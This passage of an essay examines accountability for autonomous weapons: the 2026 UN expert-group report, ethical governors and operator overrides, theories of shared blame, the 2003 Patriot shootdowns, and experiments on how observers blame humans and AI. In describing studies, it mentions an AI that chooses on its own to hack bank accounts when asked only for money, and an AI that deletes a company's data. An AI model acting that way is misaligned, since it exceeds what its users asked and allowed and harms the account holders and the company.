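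Such a review suits a rifle better than software that changes every month. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification covers a system at one moment under specified conditions, and becomes less meaningful if the weapon keeps learning in the field. The same applies to a governor whose owner changes its rules. The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. Removing the school rule would clearly qualify, so a state following this provision could not treat the change as a routine update.

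The government that wants a weapon conducts the legal review itself, often in secret. A lawyer may find it hard to object to a change to the weapon when the officials who asked for it are the lawyer's superiors.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The expert group, backed by 128 states, adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Its December draft had a part on accountability, under which states would have to ensure that individuals remain accountable, by operating weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and have effective ways of investigating incidents. The draft also recommended that states train people to understand what the weapons can and cannot do.

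The July draft still included calls for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted version omitted all four, along with the references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening the text. The adopted version kept measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

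The most important deletion for designers and manufacturers was a paragraph telling states not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained on 3 September why he had dropped it, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the final text gives no responsibility to the technology companies that build these systems.

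The definition may not exactly fit the drone in Zaporizhzhia. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on 4 September that a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose within a category of targets. He distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out. Propane tanks in general are a category, but the tanks at one petrol station might be a specific group, so a government accused of such an attack could argue that its drone fell outside the definition.

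Two ICRC proposals would have covered both attacks more clearly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would have ruled out the drones near Bakhmut. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A petrol station is not military by nature, even when an army refuels its lorries there.

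States also reserved their positions. Türkiye stated that it would conduct legal reviews only in line with its own obligations, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. Without the code, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the manufacturer wrote a faulty rule or the buyer removed a correct one.

The report went to a review conference of the weapons convention in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that countries gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. More than 95 countries supported a binding agreement during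 the conference, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the convention works by consensus. The ICRC regretted the outcome, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was still open.

The December draft's provisions on deactivation partly addressed overrides that stop a weapon, but the draft did not specify who may override a refusal to fire or who must record the removal of a legal constraint. Governments can set these rules without a treaty. A defence ministry could write into its next contract that nobody, including the ministry, may remove a legal constraint without a legal review and a named person's signature.

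## How responsibility is shared, and how blame is shifted onto operators

If an army required signatures for removing a constraint as well as for overriding one, an inquiry could identify several people who were involved. They might include the programmer who certified the rule, the official who changed it, the commander who approved the mission, the superior who gave the second authorization and the operator. The inquiry might be tempted to treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided among them.

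### Why blame does not come in shares

Compensation has a fixed total, so the more one person at fault pays, the less the others owe. If a strike destroys a house worth $100,000, the family should receive $100,000, however many people were at fault.

Blame has no fixed total, so one person's blame does not shrink because someone else is also to blame. Suppose an operator reads that a vehicle is an ambulance, sees the stretchers and overrides the weapon's refusal to fire, and a superior who has read the same warning turns the second key. If they divided the blame equally, each would bear half. If an inquiry then found that the superior had been asleep and a faulty program had turned the second key, the operator would bear all of it, despite having done, seen and believed exactly the same things. Dividing blame would also give armies a reason to collect more signatures, because ten officers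 who approved an attack on an ambulance would each bear only a tenth of the blame.

Even compensation law does not always divide liability into separate shares. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that under the American rule of joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victim the full compensation, although the victim can collect it only once. In their example, a victim who is 1 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss can collect the remaining $99,000 from a defendant who is also only 1 per cent at fault, if the main culprit has no money.

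One person can be more to blame than another without the two dividing a fixed total of blame, just as one can be taller without the two dividing a fixed total of height. Other people's conduct can reduce someone's blame, but only by changing what that person knew, controlled or was free to do. If an engineer wrongly assures an operator that the camera never mistakes an ambulance for a lorry, the operator may have an excuse. The operator would have the same excuse if the engineer had made the mistake innocently, because the excuse depends on what the operator reasonably believed.

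So when an operator accepts "all responsibility" for an override, as Arkin's team wanted, this takes nothing away from anyone else.

### Responsibility in the chain of command

*Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) uses the structure of armies to answer Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

1. A military hierarchy gives different decisions to people at different levels, and limits the autonomy of those below.
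2. People in the hierarchy are responsible for the decisions they make, including the limits they set.
3. An army can make an autonomous weapon operate within the same hierarchy.
4. The weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can therefore be responsible for what it does.

This adds officials and ministers, who are missing from Sparrow's list of those who might be responsible. It can also include the operator who overrides a refusal, because the override is one more decision by a person whose options others have limited.

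But a hierarchy can distribute blame only if somebody deserves it. If the programmer, the officer and the minister all took reasonable care, the chain of command determines who must explain the deaths, even though there may be nobody in it to blame. Sparrow was mainly worried about cases like this.

### Acting together

The philosopher Miller (2025) gives a fuller account of how several people can be responsible for one death. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video, and its analysts correctly conclude that he is. The commander gives the order and the operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action because each person acts in the belief that together they will achieve an end they all share. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

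Miller distinguishes this moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which comes with a role. An army's rules might make the commander alone institutionally responsible for the strike, while the whole crew remains morally responsible for it. An acceptance screen could instead make the operator institutionally responsible, but the superior and the others would still be morally responsible.

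Institutions can also create new responsibilities. Miller thinks armies can close some responsibility gaps by redesigning roles. The earlier example of a general who promises to review every strike fits this view, because anyone who has that job and neglects it is at fault in the ordinary way.

On Miller's account, the operator and the superior with the second key act together in an override because both want to destroy the vehicle. The programmer who wrote the rule protecting ambulances wanted the opposite and has no part in that action. But Miller also holds that designers, manufacturers and operators who know that a weapon is unpredictable share responsibility for the bad outcomes of deploying it. The programmer may therefore be jointly responsible for putting the weapon into service but not for this attack.

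Miller would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop. He thinks armies should prefer weapons that need approval for each attack, but that a supervised weapon may be acceptable under strict conditions where those would not work. For example, if dozens of aircraft attack a warship far from any civilians, sailors cannot judge each target, but they can decide whether to let the ship's defences start and when to stop them. The case is harder if a single suicide pilot is approaching a city with a huge bomb and there is no time to check the identification properly. Miller treats these cases as dilemmas whose answers may vary, and holds the commanders who decide to use the weapon jointly responsible for the results.

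He also says a supervisor is responsible for failing to override when the rules require it and for overriding when the rules forbid it. He has in mind people who can stop a weapon, but the principle applies equally to people who can make it fire.

One obvious military reason to design a weapon that nobody can override is that an enemy can jam a radio link or use it to find the operator. The Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their own communications. Miller finds it "very difficult to see" why anyone would design such a weapon when they could design a supervised one. The military reason does not show that these weapons are acceptable, but a prohibition would disadvantage some armies more than Miller suggests.

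### Too many hands

A common objection to any account of shared responsibility is the problem of "many hands". When many people each contribute a little to a disaster, each contribution may seem too small to deserve blame.

Suppose six officials each approve a modest saving on an autonomous weapon, such as a cheaper camera, a shorter training course or less frequent map updates. Each saving adds half a percentage point to the chance that an attack hits the wrong vehicle. Together, the savings cause about three in every hundred attacks to hit the wrong vehicle, but each official can say that half a percentage point is hardly anything.

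One reply is that any of the six could have worked out that their saving would lead to about five wrongful attacks in every thousand. Miller replies that joint responsibility can extend to people who contributed very little, and to those who merely failed to prevent or report what others were doing. He suggests that the unit or institution could be criminally liable, with commanders punished more heavily than subordinates.

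Neither reply covers officials who reasonably believed that somebody else was adding up the risks. Punishing the whole unit would also be unfair to a member who had objected. The best remedy seems to be to make one person responsible for the total risk and give them the power to refuse further savings. If the army never created that job, we can ask whether its leaders should have seen the need for it. Sometimes they could not have, and in those cases nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.

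### One ambulance and four outcomes

The table uses the example of a drone that can refuse to attack ambulances. The laws of war protect an ambulance unless the enemy uses it for hostile acts, such as carrying gunmen into battle. The designer wrote and tested the drone's rules, and the commander approved the mission and holds the second key.

| What happens | Designer | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
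| The refusal is sound. The operator sees stretchers but overrides it, and the strike kills the patients. | Must explain why the design allows an override | To blame for the deaths, or for turning the key without reading the warning | To blame for the deaths |
| The refusal is false, because gunmen are using the vehicle. The operator overrides it, and the strike also kills a family hidden in a cellar. | To blame if the override skipped a check for civilians without saying so | Must explain the strike; to blame if they knew about the skipped check and kept quiet | Must explain the strike; not to blame if they checked carefully |
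| The refusal is false, but the operator leaves it in place. The gunmen kill four soldiers. | To blame if careless testing missed the error | To blame if they knew about such errors and arranged no other support | Must explain the decision; to blame only if the evidence was clear and there was time to act |
| There is no refusal, because the rule covers the red cross but not the red crescent. The strike kills the patients. | To blame for the missing rule | To blame if the list of rules showed the omission | To blame only if they could recognise the ambulance and stop the attack |

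If the operator can see the stretchers, a designer who provided a clear warning has done what we would want. The designer must still explain why they included an override, and would need a good explanation if they knew that this army regularly overrode such refusals.

The operator may have acted rightly even though the family in the cellar died. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attackers could reasonably have known, so a death they could not have foreseen does not make the machine's mistaken refusal correct. But in Arkin's design, when an operator overrides a refusal, the system skips the governor's search for the least harmful way to attack. If that search would have revealed the cellar, and the screen did not show that the search had been skipped, the designer contributed to the deaths in a way the operator could not have known about.

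The gunmen are to blame for killing four soldiers and for misusing an ambulance. This does not excuse a commander who had known for weeks that the drone mistook painted lorries for ambulances. The operator is easier to defend, because someone who is unsure whether a vehicle is carrying patients should usually hold fire.

An operator watching several drones may have no chance to notice the red crescent on an ambulance. The commander has more time. Anyone who sends an autonomous drone to a country whose ambulances carry the red crescent ought to check that the drone recognises it.

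Only the two overrides leave a signed acceptance of responsibility. An investigator who starts with the signatures will find the operator who had good reason to attack the gunmen, but nobody to hold responsible for the red crescent ambulance, even though a designer's carelessness may have killed everyone inside.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person, such as an operator, who takes the blame when a complicated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system at the expense of the nearest human, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

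In one of her examples, operators overrode an automatic safety system. In March 1979 a fault in the water supply at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down a reactor, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which wrongly suggested that there was plenty of water, so they switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium melted.

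Newspapers blamed human error for the Three Mile Island accident, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been minor. Years later a journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse. But managers had known for weeks about the filter problem that started the accident, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved money. The designers had also given the operators a misleading display.

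If the operators had needed to type their names before switching off the pumps, the record would have shown who did it, when, and that they had acknowledged a warning about the reactor core. This would all have been true, and it would have made the newspapers' story more convincing. But the record would have left out the misleading reading unless the system also stored what the instruments displayed.

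An acceptance screen on a weapon can also shift blame onto the operator. Other people choose the wording of the warning, the time allowed for reading it, and the quality of the map, and they can decide what the operator must sign. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) argues that who counts as responsible for a military robot depends on continuing negotiations among the people involved. A junior operator probably has little influence on those negotiations and first sees the result on the console.

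The signature also looks like consent, so after a disaster officials can say that the operator read the warning and agreed to bear the consequences. It will be hard to convince the public that the operator had seen forty similar warnings that day, or that the army had never said how many were mistaken.

A guilty operator could use Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone as a defence. The idea describes misplaced blame, but the operator who saw the stretchers and fired deserves blame, even if the manufacturer is eager to point this out. An inquiry therefore still has to establish what the operator knew and controlled.

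### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system, a largely automatic weapon, killed people on its own side. On 22 March, according to FlightGlobal, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The system had classified one of the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

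The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in the thirty-day campaign the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

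An operator could easily come to trust the system too much. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, although not every sortie passed near a battery. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its eleven engagements were wrongful, or 18 per cent, which matches the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports. A crew could watch thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely and still be wrong to trust the system in nearly one in five of its attacks.

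The board did not treat the crews as the main problem. It wanted better identification equipment and communications, and more control for operators, which would require new software, displays and training. Its task was to draw lessons, not to judge individuals, so its findings do not show how the army treated the crews. The American think tank CNAS (2017) also described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

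*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the choices that senior procurement officials and contractors made about software. It makes the same argument about the Vincennes, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS McCain and the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, without denying that people at the scene made mistakes.

The Patriot case therefore counts against the idea that inquiries always stop at the operator, since experts with enough time and access can look further. It is less reassuring about how the public assigns blame when people hear only the first few days of news, as happened after Three Mile Island.

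Having the crews sign to accept responsibility before firing would have added little, because the record would have confirmed that they acted on a warning of an incoming missile, as they were trained to do. An ethical governor using the same identification data would probably not have blocked the shots, so there would have been nothing to override. Giving the operators more control, as the board recommended, would also have made them responsible for more, which is fair only if they also receive the better displays and training.

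### How signatures can protect operators

Signatures can also make other people's roles clearer. In an operating theatre, a nurse may sign a sheet confirming the number of swabs. If a swab is left inside the patient, the sheet protects a surgeon who reasonably relied on the count, but not one who saw that a swab was missing and closed the wound anyway.

An army could do something similar with weapons that refuse. The designer would sign for what the ambulance rule covers, the map official for the date of the latest update, and the commander for having told operators how often refusals are mistaken. An operator who wrongly overrode a refusal could then show what the others had assured them of. If only the operator signs, it may be hard to work out later what part the others played.

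The wording of the statement an operator signs also matters. An operator can truthfully sign "I have read the warning and checked the live video for patients". "I accept full responsibility for the consequences" is less clear, and because of the redundancy dilemma, signing it cannot make a careful operator blameworthy. It may also mislead others, since a designer who knows that an operator will sign for everything may test the next rule less carefully. The narrower statement does not change the designer's job.

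Adding signatures helps only up to a point. If fifteen people sign, each may assume that the other fourteen have checked, and wrongly think that sharing responsibility reduces their own. The record would then make it look as if fifteen people had been careful, even if nobody had looked at the camera. Each signature should therefore cover a check that only that person has to make.

### How observers assign blame

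Outsiders often divide blame, and experiments help predict whom they will blame after an override. In the survey for Arkin's project in the 2000s, people blamed a robot's designer less when a soldier controlled the robot. Later researchers have compared groups who read slightly different versions of the same story.

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but a child enters the blast zone. The researchers told 720 people that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They excluded people who denied that a machine could be a moral agent, who made up 29 per cent of those told about the AI and 51 per cent of those told about the drone.

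Among the rest, 26 per cent thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel, and 15 per cent thought the pilot was wrong to launch. The pattern was reversed for the machines, with 20 per cent objecting to cancelling and 28 per cent to launching. Blame ratings showed a similar but small difference. After statistical adjustment, cancelling drew 7.2 points more blame than launching for the pilot, on a 100-point scale, and 7.2 points less for the machines.

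The difference does not seem to come from different ideas of what humans and machines ought to do, because participants in two further studies, of 549 and 556 people, thought the strike about equally obligatory for all three. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of the chain of command, so an approved order justifies launching and makes cancelling harder to justify. When they told participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, but this change narrowly missed statistical significance.

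An operator who leaves a weapon's refusal in place against a commander's wishes resembles the pilot who cancels a strike. If the public wants the attack, the operator may expect more blame for holding fire than for firing. This would encourage operators to override the refusal, while the signature discourages them. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether anyone outside the unit hears about the refusal. Most participants in these studies favoured the strike, so the results might differ for a less popular attack.

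In their experiment on Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, Kneer and Christen (*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 2024) also asked 307 people how responsible the pilot was. On average, participants rated an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot but still above the middle of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to resist blaming a machine. They rated the commander more responsible when the pilot was an AI, and the average for pilot and commander together did not differ significantly between the two versions. Participants seem to have moved some responsibility from the pilot to the commander, although nobody had told them to keep the total the same.

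In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States how much they blamed a user and an AI system for a theft from bank accounts, rating each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, the user's average blame was about 87 and the AI's 47. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

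Overriding a weapon's refusal to attack one vehicle is closer to ordering the theft, because the operator chooses both the goal and the means. So we should expect people to put most of the blame on the operator. But the user in this story wanted to steal, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would judge an operator who sincerely believes that the vehicle is full of gunmen.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests to the story, people blamed the user less, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Blame did not fall in this way when the user had ordered the hacking. An army could use this effect to reduce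 a commander's blame for loose instructions that led to disaster, by describing the weapon as many separate components.

Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied how people assign blame in stories that included military decisions. When participants blamed one party more, they blamed the other less, whether the parties were humans or machines. They also blamed those who broke a norm more than those who followed one, and did so equally for humans and machines. Whether a party broke a norm is a better guide to blame than how close it was to the harm.

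### When observers cannot blame the machine

The draft UN text on autonomous weapons rules out transferring responsibility to machines. Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame instead when a similar rule stops them from blaming a machine. In their study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in civil cases about chatbots and other AI systems, including one in which an AI deleted a company's data. Each person divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI itself.

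About 36 per cent of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, the juror gave 25 to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell although it had been running the AI.

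If the company should take over the AI's whole share of the blame, some of that share went to the wrong people in 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI. This standard may be too strict, because a juror could reasonably raise everyone else's share in proportion. Users or victims still received more than their proportional share in 27 per cent of these responses. Ruling out blame for the AI therefore does not guarantee that its share moves to the people who built or deployed it. After an override, the blame would most obviously move to the operator who signed.

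These jurors were ordinary people judging civil cases, and the exercise required their percentages to add up to 100. That requirement suits a court that has to divide a payment, but an inquiry into a killing would do better to assess each person's knowledge, control and freedom to choose separately.

People's judgments in these experiments do not settle who is responsible. A computer program is not blameworthy just because a third of jurors blame it, and people who want a strike can be wrong to condemn a pilot for cancelling it. The results are a reason to be careful about the order in which people hear the evidence. A board that sees a signed warning before it learns that the map was outdated may treat the map as the operator's excuse. It could instead start with the map, the rules and the display, and open the override log only once it knows what the operator had to work with.
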